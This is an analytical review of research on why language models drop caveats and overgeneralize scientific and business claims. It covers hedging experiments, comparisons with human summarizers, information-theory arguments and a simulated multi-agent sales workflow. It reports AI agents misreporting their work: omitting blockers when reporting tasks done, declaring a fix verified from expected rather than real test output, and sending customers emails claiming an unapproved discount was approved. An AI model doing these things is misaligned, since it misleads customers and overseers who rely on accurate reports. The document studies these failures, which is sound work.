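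A trained dislike of caveats doesn't explain these results any better. If training had given Sonnet a fixed penalty for sounding unsure, it would apply equally whether the details went to a repository or to private notes. In terms of the earlier budget-and-value model, the instruction seems to have changed how useful the caveat appeared in that sentence. Sonnet may have treated the repository as part of the published record and its private notes as preparation, but the experiment can't show this.

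None of these accounts easily explains why, with Supporting Information, Sonnet kept more caveats when the instruction explicitly directed the comparison away from the manuscript (24) than when it didn't (13). The stronger instruction also omitted the word "detailed", so the two differed in more than strength. Small changes in wording evidently have a large effect here, which is a reason not to read too much into any single count.

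### Which instructions bring the caveat back?

Kim then added "Be accurate and complete" to the instruction that had reduced Sonnet's qualified sentences to zero. Sonnet still produced none, while Opus produced 27 in 29 identifiable attempts. The reminder may have been too easy to satisfy, since Sonnet's sentences were accurate and the manuscript and repository together were complete.

The other addition was a rule that any qualification affecting how to read the reported value belongs beside that value, not in the repository. With this rule, Sonnet qualified 25 of its 30 sentences and Opus qualified all 30. Sonnet also described the spread across settings in 20 sentences, compared with 8 when it had written a sentence and a note with no assignment. The rule therefore cancelled the effect of the assignment and also moved Sonnet toward the more informative caveat.

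The rule was 23 words long and the reminder four, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rule worked because it was specific or because it was longer. The check on sentence length didn't cover sentences written under the rule, so some of them may have exceeded the limit. Every test used data with a real disagreement, and a model following the same rule might add pointless warnings to results that agree.

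#### With 120 words

In a further test, Opus and Sonnet wrote the computational section in at most 120 words. All 180 paragraphs contained a numerical qualification, whether or not the instructions said to leave the comparison to the repository. That instruction had removed every qualification from Sonnet's 25-word sentences.

The assignment still had some effect. Sonnet described the spread across settings in all 30 paragraphs without the assignment, in 24 with it, and in 23 when Kim also added the placement rule. Whenever the paragraph omitted the spread, the repository note included it. The placement rule may have failed because the paragraphs already included a qualification that affects how to read the value, S5's disagreement with the experiment. Opus included the spread every time.

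The longer version had more caveats, as the compression explanation predicts, but Kim warns that the task changed along with the length. In the short version, the model filled a gap in someone else's paragraph with a sentence meant mainly to name a setting. In the long version, it wrote the section from scratch, and a section about a calculation would normally discuss how well the calculation did. A cleaner test would keep the gap in the draft and give the model 25, 50 and then 120 words to fill it.

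These results all come from one developer's models and two datasets. Kim also devised some of the finer categories, such as counting descriptions of the spread separately, after seeing the main pattern. The drop from 30 to 0 is too large for those choices to matter much, but smaller differences, such as 30 versus 24, are less certain.

### From spoken to written hedges

A summary of speech can lose many hedges and still keep a cautious tone. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba, summarize the transcripts of 74 Japanese videos about medicine. Each transcript was at least 10,000 characters long. They then counted conversational hedges, such as "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", and formal hedges, such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases".

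Per word, the summaries contained fewer conversational hedges and more formal ones than the original texts, but fewer hedges overall. They also contained fewer words expressing certainty. Wake and colleagues conclude that summarizing did not simply make the texts more assertive.

These are rates, so the summaries probably contained fewer formal hedges in total than the much longer transcripts. But the model either kept formal hedges more often than the average word or added new ones. Either way, the result doesn't fit a general penalty on hedging, which should have made both kinds rarer. Compression explains the drop in conversational hedges reasonably well, since an expression like "kind of" is often just filler in speech and can be removed without losing meaning. Imitation explains both changes, because a model that had learned how written summaries sound would replace conversational hedges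 with formal ones.

Replacing one hedge with another would also complicate the counts. If a speaker says that a treatment "might" work and the summary mentions "a possibility" that it works, the caveat has survived, but a word count would record one conversational hedge lost and one formal hedge gained. Wake and colleagues didn't match individual claims with their summaries, so we can't tell from their results how many caveats disappeared and how many were only reworded.

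They also tried two ways of shortening that involve less rewriting. In the first, a model copied sentences about health unchanged. In a sample of eight videos it found only 23% of the relevant sentences, yet the rate of hedges in the shortened texts did not change significantly, so the model seems to have dropped hedges roughly in proportion to everything else. This suggests that rewriting changed the mix of hedges more than shortening did. The second method, which retrieved relevant passages, made conversational hedges rarer but did not significantly change the rate of formal ones. This result is weaker evidence about shortening alone, because the method can retrieve model-written summaries as well as original passages.

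Another language model judged whether each video was medically sound. It wrongly rated one of the 64 misleading videos as sound when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. The summaries had also lost emotional language and gained technical and institutional terms. Wake and colleagues suggest that these changes may have caused the errors by making dubious advice look more authoritative, but they did not test this by restoring the lost words. Only ten of the videos were sound, and one researcher assigned all the labels.

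### Obstacles missing from a report

An agent that reports on its own work can also drop caveats. For example, it may say a task is done without mentioning that a file was missing and it completed only part of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

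OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company treats such omissions as a problem of honesty rather than length. Brevity could still contribute, since the announcement also says that both models need fewer output tokens (the pieces of words in which models write) for demanding tasks. But some of the saving may come from the reasoning that precedes an answer, so the final reports may not be shorter. The equal-length comparisons described earlier could separate the two causes.

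### What does recovery by instruction prove?

When an added instruction restores a caveat and the text still fits the limit, the limit did not force the model to drop it. In Kim's experiment, the model could also evidently identify which information mattered, since the placement rule never mentioned the twelve settings or their disagreement. The running summaries that Zhu and colleagues tested were different. The prompt already required every name and number and the text still exceeded the limit, so no wording of the prompt could have kept everything.

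However, if an instruction brings the caveat back, that doesn't prove the word limit was irrelevant. The model may have dropped another detail to make room, and with more words it might have included both. To find out, researchers would have to record what disappears when the caveat returns. Space was scarce if a useful detail goes each time, but not if the model cuts only filler or nothing at all.

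Recovery also can't show why the model left the caveat out, because a clear instruction would restore it under any of several explanations. As with the prompts about preserving certainty, the instruction may outweigh a habit from preference training. Or perhaps the model learned from published papers that a sentence naming a parameter set rarely contains a warning, and the instruction marks this sentence as an exception. The model may also have given the caveat a low value, or taken the request to put the details elsewhere as a request to leave them out here.

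In Kim's experiment, instructions both removed the caveats and restored them. The same trained model qualified every sentence under one set of instructions and none under another, so training alone can't explain the difference. Training may still explain why Sonnet reacted much more strongly to the assignment than Opus did. But the two models differ in more than their preference training, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

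Comparing the caveat with another detail of the same length, as proposed earlier, would help here. The simulations each ran for 100,000 cycles after an initial settling period. Reporting this takes about as many words as the caveat, but it has no bearing on how certain the result is. Researchers could ask for a sentence with room for both details and assign the full account of both to the repository. If the model left the number of cycles out of the manuscript as often as the eightyfold spread, it would be applying a general rule about where details belong. If it left out the spread more often, even though people rated the spread as more important, that would suggest a bias against caveats.

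## Do human summarizers lose caveats too?

People who write summaries also have to leave things out, but they aren't trained with a reward model. If expert writers keep many more caveats than language models do at the same length, length limits can't fully explain why models drop them. If people drop just as many, models may have learned the habit from human writing. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because people and models differ in many other ways and writers are also rewarded for their work, for example with an editor's approval.

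### What people cut first

In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had crowd workers shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* from about 2,000 characters each to target lengths ranging from 1,000 characters down to 64. Other workers then judged which facts about the participants, treatment, outcomes and conclusion each summary fully captured.

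When people summarized the abstract directly, facts about the participants, such as their ages and number, made up 35% of the fully captured facts in 500-character summaries but only 14% in 64-character ones. The conclusion's share barely changed, from 14% to 13%. At 64 characters, people kept the finding and cut details about who was studied, much as the compression explanation predicts.

Under the same length limits, workers who did well on a quiz about the medical topic lost significantly fewer facts than those who did badly, so knowledge mattered as well as length. An expert's summary therefore shows how much can fit into a given space, which may be more than most people would keep. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked facts, not hedges, so their results apply to scope qualifiers but not to words like "may".

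### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee, who supplied the earlier example about dulaglutide, compared models with experts directly. They began with 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, and some also wrote 600 summaries of full-length medical articles.

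The researchers labeled a text "generalized" if at least one of its conclusions was a generic claim, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They labeled all other texts "restricted". A model overgeneralized when it turned a restricted text into a generalized summary. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, labeled 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

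Some models received three prompts. One asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the last added "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized. Only 20 of the abstracts were generalized themselves. The first four models are the older ones.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
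|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not run | not run |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not run | not run |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not run | not run |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not run | not run |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The models had far more chances to broaden a conclusion than to narrow one, because there were 80 restricted abstracts and only 20 generalized ones. Percentages are therefore a fairer comparison than counts. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted abstracts (60%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 generalized ones (15%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 (18%) and narrowed 3 (15%). Its two rates are nearly equal, although 20 abstracts are too few to estimate the narrowing rate precisely.

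Peters and Chin-Yee report that no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts. That is a little too favorable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalized summaries, while ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that did differ, produced 41.

The broadening came from generics and shifts to the present tense. Across all 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 summaries and removed them in 17. It changed past tense to present in 41 and present to past in 8. It added advice in 5 summaries and dropped it in 7, and the other three older models also dropped advice more often than they added it.

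#### Asking for accuracy

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the instruction may backfire in the same way as telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

One simpler possibility is that most people wouldn't consider a generic such as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" inaccurate, so the instruction doesn't rule it out. The instruction may also have produced longer summaries, which are more likely to be labeled "generalized" because one broad conclusion is enough.

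Either way, lack of space doesn't explain the result. Asking the models to be accurate doesn't reduce the space they have, unless it somehow led them to write less.

#### Newer models

The newer GPT and Llama models mostly overgeneralized more than the older ones. The odds of a generalized conclusion were about 2.6 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 as in the original abstracts, 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3.

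Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that tuning for helpfulness is responsible. As support, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview when they tested it and overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because a public preview has probably had preference training too. The trend fits the preference explanation, but newer models also differ from older ones in size, pretraining data and how much they write.

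#### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7. This seems to conflict with Belem and colleagues' finding that greedy decoding increased certainty inflation.

But Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope, while Belem and colleagues measured certainty, and a model can change one without the other. The tasks also differed. A model summarizing an abstract at temperature zero may stick closely to the source's wording, including its past tense. Belem and colleagues' science prompts steered models away from that wording, so the most probable words were less likely to be the source's. Nobody has tested this explanation, and neither result supports a general rule about temperature until someone measures scope and certainty in the same summaries.

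### Models against experts

Peters and Chin-Yee compared model and expert summaries of 100 articles about clinical studies. The expert summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which specialists summarize new research for other clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions, but the models' summaries were (odds ratio 6.72). The models' summaries were also more likely to contain them than the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

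The claim that models were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize is based on this odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of frequencies. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalized, multiplying the odds by 4.85 would give about 68% for the models, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

The combined figure also averages over large differences between models. Converting the published coefficients to odds ratios gives about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude models, which did best on the abstracts.

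#### Were the summaries the same length?

Peters and Chin-Yee don't report matching the lengths of the expert and model summaries. This is a serious omission for the question of compression, because a length difference in either direction could have widened the gap between them. If the experts had more room, they could have kept more qualifiers for that reason alone. If the models wrote more, they had more sentences in which to make a broad claim.

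Nobody appears to have rerun the study on models from 2026, but a newer comparison did measure length. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources were fiction, scientific papers, news, recorded talks and European Union law. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, yet people rated them more faithful and more informative.

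The human summaries also had more modifiers per noun phrase. In "young people with type 2 diabetes", for example, both "young" and "with type 2 diabetes" modify "people". Many scope qualifiers have this form, so the result suggests that skilled writers can fit more of them into less space. Liu and colleagues didn't count hedges or check which modifiers came from the source. Still, the human writers had less room and were more faithful, which is hard to explain if compression is the only reason caveats get dropped.

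The same ratings suggest how preference training could contribute to dropped caveats. People rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent but less faithful than the human ones. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall judgment can fail to separate fluency from content, and preference training usually relies on such judgments.

One result favors the models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that a model's scientific summaries of cancer research were 88.9% faithful, against 61.6% for experts' plain-language summaries. But the two sets came from different collections and were written for different readers. Both people and models tend to depart from the source more when they rewrite a paper for patients than when they condense it for scientists.

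#### Which humans?

Doctors who write for other doctors are unusually careful, and university press offices do worse. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* covers health-related press releases that major British universities issued in 2011. A third or more gave stronger advice than the journal article, made a stronger claim about cause and effect, or applied results from non-human research to people. Exaggeration in a press release strongly predicted exaggeration in the news.

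Exaggerated press releases did not get more news coverage, according to Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, so their writers had not necessarily learned that exaggeration works. The paper also notes that scientists approve university press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* attributes most exaggeration to a wish to be clear and have an impact, not to a deliberate attempt to mislead. The reduction reported in its title shows that the habit can change.

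So the size of the gap between people and models depends on which people write the summaries. If the models had been compared with press officers, the odds ratio might have been much closer to 1, as Peters and Chin-Yee more or less acknowledge. Even journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of findings in the data Belem and colleagues used. The *Journal Watch* result shows that people can keep a source's scope when they summarize it, but not that they usually do.

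### Does the present tense always overstate?

The count of overgeneralizations treats minor and serious changes alike, as two of the published examples show. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" but kept the population and the cautious verb. In the other example, a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients, and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". This change is much more serious, because a procedure can be performed successfully without curing the patient.

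Grawitch makes a broader version of this criticism in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. An abstract is one of the most constrained parts of a paper, while authors use the discussion section to explain what their results might mean for others. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. On this view, the study measures how closely models follow the text and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

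Peters and Chin-Yee don't appear to have replied, but their standard, that a user who asks only for a summary should get the source's own claims, partly answers the objection. The comparison with experts also used full-length articles, so it doesn't depend on treating abstracts as the standard. Grawitch's objection to that comparison is that *Journal Watch* is itself a narrow kind of writing.

Abstracts may also be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open OpenAI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. In six of the eight journals, the discussion stated it least strongly, below both the abstract and the conclusion. In the other two, from the humanities and social sciences, the sections were similar. The ratings came from one model, and no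 human checked them. They also measured only how strongly a result was stated, and a heavily hedged discussion can still apply a finding to more people than the abstract does.

Tense has a modest effect on how widely readers think a finding applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people conclusions from psychology and medicine in different wordings. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applied, people rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than present-tense generics. Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished between the two more sharply than laypeople, who took even past-tense claims to apply quite widely. Restoring the past tense would therefore make a summary more faithful, but it might not stop the public from reading too much into it.

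Grawitch also tried the original prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the flagged generalizations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the check anecdotal. It covered only one article, which was itself about overgeneralization, so it doesn't show whether newer models have improved.

### Did models learn the habit from human writing?

If the imitation explanation is right, models learned to drop caveats in pretraining, from the way people usually state findings. In the Live Science article *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine, co-founder of Private AI, said that models inherit oversimplifications from science journalism.

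Scientific papers could teach the same habit. Of the 200 abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, 108 had generalized conclusions, and only 20 of those were medical. So 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts were already generalized. The four older models wrote between 83 and 91 generalized summaries of those abstracts, close to the number in the originals. Nearly all of the added generalizations were in medicine, where abstracts are normally restricted. This is what we would expect if most of these models had one general style for reporting science and applied it to clinical trials as well. (There was also little room for an increase above 88.)

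Limited access to full papers may strengthen the effect. Thelwall points out that copyright and paywalls can leave a model with only a paper's abstract. If abstracts state results more strongly than discussion sections do, the model would learn the stronger version.

Imitation doesn't easily explain why models differ so much. With the simple prompt, the number of generalized medical summaries ranged from 19 to 89 across models. Developers probably train on much of the same public text, so differences this large may come from later training, although developers seldom publish enough about their data to check. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters adds that many of the original articles had no problematic generalizations, but their summaries did. The models therefore weren't copying these generalizations from the articles, but they could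 still have been imitating other texts.

#### What do people say they want?

Under the preference explanation, raters like broad, confident claims. Peters and colleagues asked people which wording would best report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of those who chose a wording, 64% picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% picked the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of its answers, one of which included the reason that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it in 4%.

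If raters applied these stated views, preference training would teach models to write "suggests". But when the same people rated individual conclusions, they found the hedged versions slightly less credible than the generics. Peters and colleagues think this is because some hedged versions used "might", which many people considered too vague. People may also approve of hedges in principle but be less impressed when they read one. A rater choosing between two summaries could be in either frame of mind, so the survey doesn't settle what preference training rewards.

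#### Separating imitation from preference training

The obvious test is to compare base models with their post-trained versions, but finished models can also provide some evidence. Researchers could give a model one finding and ask for a sentence for a press release, a *Journal Watch* summary, a paper's discussion and its conclusion. A model that imitates this writing should vary its caution as human writers do, and should sometimes weaken a claim. Based on Thelwall's ratings, its discussion sentence should be more cautious than its conclusion sentence in chemistry or health research, but not in social science. A model with a uniform preference for assertive wording would instead make all the sentences more certain.

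Even if models dropped caveats in the same way as human summarizers, the cause would remain uncertain, because raters may also reward a press release for sounding like one. A more decisive experiment would control the pretraining text. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a base model on press releases and another on an equal amount of *Journal Watch*, then give both the same preference training. If the first copy dropped more caveats when summarizing the same papers at the same length, the difference in pretraining text would be the cause. Researchers could test the effect of preference training by giving identical copies different preference comparisons.

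## What happens when several agents pass a message on?

If a summary turns "may reduce" into "reduces" and a second agent works only from that summary, the second agent can't restore the "may" except by guessing. Information theory has a general result about this, called the data processing inequality. It concerns a chain *X* → *Y* → *Z*, in which *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. Here *X* could be a research paper, *Y* a summary of it, and *Z* a report that another agent writes from the summary. The inequality is

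*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, as before. In words, the report can't provide more information about the paper than the summary does.

The proof is short. We can split the information that the summary and the report jointly provide about the paper in two ways:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

The bar means "for someone who already has". The report adds nothing about the paper for someone who already has the summary, so *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) is zero. The last term, *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*), can't be negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) can't exceed *I*(*X*;*Y*). The last term is also the loss at the second handoff, since it measures what someone who has only the report could still learn about the paper from the summary.

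The inequality stops applying if the second agent can open the paper or ask its author, because the report can then include information from the paper that the summary left out.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used the inequality to compare one agent that has all the information with a team that passes messages. The single agent could always write the same message itself and then act as the recipient would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the recipient's. This limit applies to ideal agents, but a real model might miss a "may" deep in a long report and notice it in the first line of a good handoff. When Tran and Kiela gave both designs the same amount of reasoning, the single agent generally matched or beat the teams on questions that required combining several facts.

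### Does the inequality predict a drift towards certainty?

The inequality concerns only how much information survives, so it can't show whether a chain of agents drifts towards certainty or doubt. Suppose half of a set of findings are hedged, so that knowing whether a finding is hedged provides one bit of information. One agent deletes a fifth of the hedges it sees and never adds any. After one handoff, the text provides 0.61 bits about whether the source was hedged, and after a second such handoff, 0.43 bits. Another agent never deletes a hedge but adds one to a fifth of the plain findings. Its figures are also 0.61 and 0.43, even though its chain drifts towards doubt while the first drifts towards certainty.

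A chain of agents can mislead readers without losing any information. If an agent removed every hedge and added one to every plain finding, a reader who knew this rule could reverse the changes, but all other readers would misjudge how certain each finding was. To explain a drift towards certainty, we still need a cause that makes agents remove hedges more often than they add them.

### A discount that nobody approved

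In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of this kind in a simulated company. At a meeting about renewing a customer's contract, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount. Only the pricing committee can approve the discount, but it isn't at the meeting and nobody has sent it a request.

One agent reads the meeting transcript and writes a deal summary. Other agents turn the summary into a customer database entry and a sales forecast, and another drafts an email to the customer. A sales agent then decides whether to send the email, edit it or hold it back. The workflow runs for two rounds. Only the first agent sees the transcript, and the sales agent never sees the customer record. Each agent has a different job and produces a different kind of document, so this differs from having one model rewrite its own sentence five times.

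The researchers ran the workflow 150 times, using ten models under five sets of conditions. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each document and had to quote the words behind each verdict. The table gives the percentage of documents that misstated each point in the first round and in the emails:

| What the document misstated | Deal summary | Customer record | Forecast | Draft email | Sent email |
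|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tentative the manager's support was | 93.8 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| Whether anyone had made a decision | 2.1 | 28.7 | 25.3 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Whether anyone had submitted the request | 6.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 22.2 |
| Which issues were still open | 18.5 | 31.3 | 18.0 | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| The scope of the request | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The first agent lost the manager's hedge in 137 of 146 summaries, but it misstated the decision in only three and the scope in none. (Scope here concerns a business request, so this doesn't conflict with the lost study populations that Peters and Chin-Yee found.)

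### Why was the hedge the first thing to go?

The summaries almost always reported correctly that approval was missing. A model that had learned to drop anything that limits a claim should have left this out too, because it limits the claim much more than the manager's tone does. So the result counts against a general tendency to drop caveats.

This pattern fits a narrower trained preference against tentative wording quite well. "The committee has not approved this" is a caveat, but it expresses no doubt. A model that had learned to avoid only tentative wording would keep that sentence and change "is personally inclined to support" to "supports".

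Compression can also explain the pattern, if the model gave little weight to the manager's exact attitude once the summary said that nobody had decided. That would be reasonable for a sales document. But "leans towards" is only one word longer than "supports", so this explanation requires the model to have given the difference almost no weight. Imitation is just as plausible, since notes about a deal tend to record each department's position and leave out how strongly people feel. The experiment included no base models and didn't vary the length of the summary, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

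The first agent may also have failed to notice the hedge. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for unfinished work, between a writer who never understood the task and one who understood it but didn't pass that understanding on. In that study, neither using a stronger model nor telling the writer what to do removed the loss. In the discount case, researchers could ask the first agent how firm the manager's support was before it writes the summary. If it answered correctly and then wrote "supports", it would have understood the hedge and still left it out.

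### Did later agents recover the hedge?

The hedge seems to reappear as the message is passed on, with the loss rate falling from 93.8% in the deal summary to 54.9% in the customer record and 36.0% in the sent email. By the data processing inequality, the later agents can't have recovered it from documents that no longer contained it. Ma and colleagues don't explain the fall, but their counts help narrow down the reasons.

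The judge assessed 142 customer records and found the hedge misstated in 78, so 64 passed. At most 13 of those 64 can have come from summaries that kept the hedge or that the judge didn't assess. So at least 51 records passed even though the summary had already lost the manager's hedge.

Those records were probably cautious for another reason. An agent that reads "the committee has not approved this" might write "discount requested, approval pending", which doesn't overstate the manager's support because it doesn't mention the manager. The percentages also cover different sets of documents, because the judge counted a document only where the point applied. The sales agent sent just 100 emails, and the judge counted 89 of them for the hedge.

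The manager was also equally tentative in every run, so an agent that hedged everything would have scored perfectly. As with single sentences, a fair test would also need confident sources, such as a manager firmly in favor.

### How "inclined" became "approved"

Dropping the manager's hedge was not enough to give the customer false information. A document also had to misstate whether anyone had approved the discount. This second error usually appeared first in the customer record (41 runs), and less often in the second-round deal summary (15) or the draft email (9).

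The record had a status field with four permitted values, and none of them meant "one manager likes the idea and nobody has asked the committee". An agent filling in the form had to pick the nearest value, and in one run it recorded the request as reviewed. Agents could also add a note, but the software rejected any note over 200 characters. That length limit left room for the caveat, since "Finance manager personally leans towards 18%. Pricing committee has not been asked and has not approved" takes about half of it.

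The next source of error was the point where the two branches met. In 50 runs, the customer record and the deal summary disagreed about the discount. The agent that combined them chose the version that committed the company further 41 times and the more cautious one 9 times, and it never pointed out the contradiction.

This is the clearest sign in the experiment of a lean towards certainty, because the agent could have chosen either version. A shortage of space doesn't explain it well, since "pending" is no longer than "approved". A trained preference for assertive wording would explain it, but the agent may just have trusted the customer record more because it looked official. If the record usually contained the more committed version, the status field would then account for much of the lean. Researchers could test this by swapping which document contains the cautious version.

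#### What the customer was told

In 38 of the 150 runs (25.3%), the customer received an email that was wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The sales agent held back 50 emails, so 38% of the 100 it sent were wrong. All ten models produced at least one false email, from 1 in 15 runs for Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Agents also caught many errors. Signs of drift appeared in 96 runs, and in 60 of those an agent stopped the error before it reached the customer, most often when the sales agent decided whether to send the email (35 runs). (The other 36 are two fewer than the false emails, presumably because in two runs the error first appeared in the email itself.)

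The sales agent could do this without having seen the transcript because information about the missing approval had reached it in other ways. In 89.3% of runs, some document stated explicitly that approval was missing or that nobody had requested it. In 71.3% of runs, the workflow also brought in the approver, which adds new information and breaks the chain that the inequality assumes. Many of the false emails therefore came from agents that failed to use information the system still had. In one run, the same agent noticed that approval was missing and later sent an email claiming it had been given.

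#### Deadlines, extra fields and a cautious rule

The five conditions had 30 runs each. In the baseline, the financial quarter ended in 18 days, which gave the agents a reason to close the deal. The others each changed something:

| Condition | False email | Correct email | No email | False, as share of sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| No time pressure | 5 | 8 | 17 | 38% |
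| Four more fields in the record | 12 | 13 | 5 | 48% |
| Prefer the more cautious version | 5 | 16 | 9 | 24% |
| Automatic question to the approver | 7 | 13 | 10 | 35% |

Moving the end of the quarter to 120 days away, and removing the urgency from the transcript, cut the number of false emails from 9 to 5. But without a deadline the agents mostly waited, and the total number of emails also fell, from 21 to 13, so the emails they sent were almost as likely to be false as before. When the rule for combining documents told the agent to prefer the less committed version if two documents disagreed, the workflow sent as many emails as before, and fewer were false. With 30 runs each, a difference between 9 and 5 could easily be due to chance.

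The automatic question reached the approver in 29 of 30 runs, but the customer still received 7 false emails because agents didn't always update documents they had already written. One run had the opposite error. After the approver confirmed the discount, a later summary kept the outdated caveat that nobody had contacted the committee, so the sales agent held the email and asked again. The approver replied that they had already approved an identical request.

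#### The repair

Ma and colleagues then used one agent to diagnose a failed run, a second to change the workflow and a third to review the change. The change strengthened the sales agent's check before sending an email, so that emails would not describe unfinished steps as complete. In 20 new runs, the agent sent all 20 emails, and 3 of them were false.

That is 15% of sent emails, compared with 38% before, but the comparison isn't fair. The new runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the ten models in the original experiment, and there is no figure for how often it failed without the repair. The closely related GPT-5.6 Terra produced a false email in only 2 of 15 original runs. With 20 runs, the true rate after the repair could be from about 5% to 36%.

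The three remaining failures happened because no single record held the current decision, so the agent had nothing reliable to check the email against. In each case, either an old summary had overwritten a later, genuine approval, or an early document had already overstated the request's status.

The same kind of promotion occurs in systems the researchers didn't build. Their diagnosing agent read 100 logs from seven other multi-agent systems and reported a failure in 29. In one, an agent that couldn't yet run a software test passed on the output it expected, and the planning agent took this for the real result and declared the fix verified. The diagnosing agent was looking for failures, so we can't learn from its reports how often agents make the opposite mistake.

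### Formats with no place for doubt

An agent filling in a form may have to drop a caveat because the form has no field for it, even if the agent has plenty of space and no trained preference for assertive answers. For example, a search tool accepts a query but has nowhere to put "I'm not sure this is the right thing to search for". Neither a longer word limit nor different training would prevent this loss.

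Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering, because an uncertain decision comes out looking like a certain one. They describe an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but the tool receives the first query both times. The entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of doubt that is zero when one option is certain, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, just below the maximum for three options. The next agent can estimate how reliable the query looks, but it has to give the same estimate in both cases because it receives the same text.

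The distinctions a format allows matter more than how much it can hold. A field with four possible values can carry two bits, whatever the values are called. If one of the four values in the customer record had been "informal support only", the agent could have entered accurate information without needing a bigger field.

Cutting a text off at a length limit is different because a higher limit would prevent the loss. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) argues that what gets cut also depends on how the cutting rule fits the structure of the data.

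Adding a place for doubt doesn't guarantee that agents will use it well. When Ma and colleagues added four fields to the customer record, including some about the approver, false emails rose from 9 to 12. The increase could be chance, but if missing fields were the whole problem, we would expect a decrease. Agents also contacted the approver least often in this condition, in 16 of 30 runs. The researchers suggest that a filled-in approval section may look like proof that someone has done the review. Their evidence against the status field is that errors often started there, but they haven't yet shown that a better field would prevent them.

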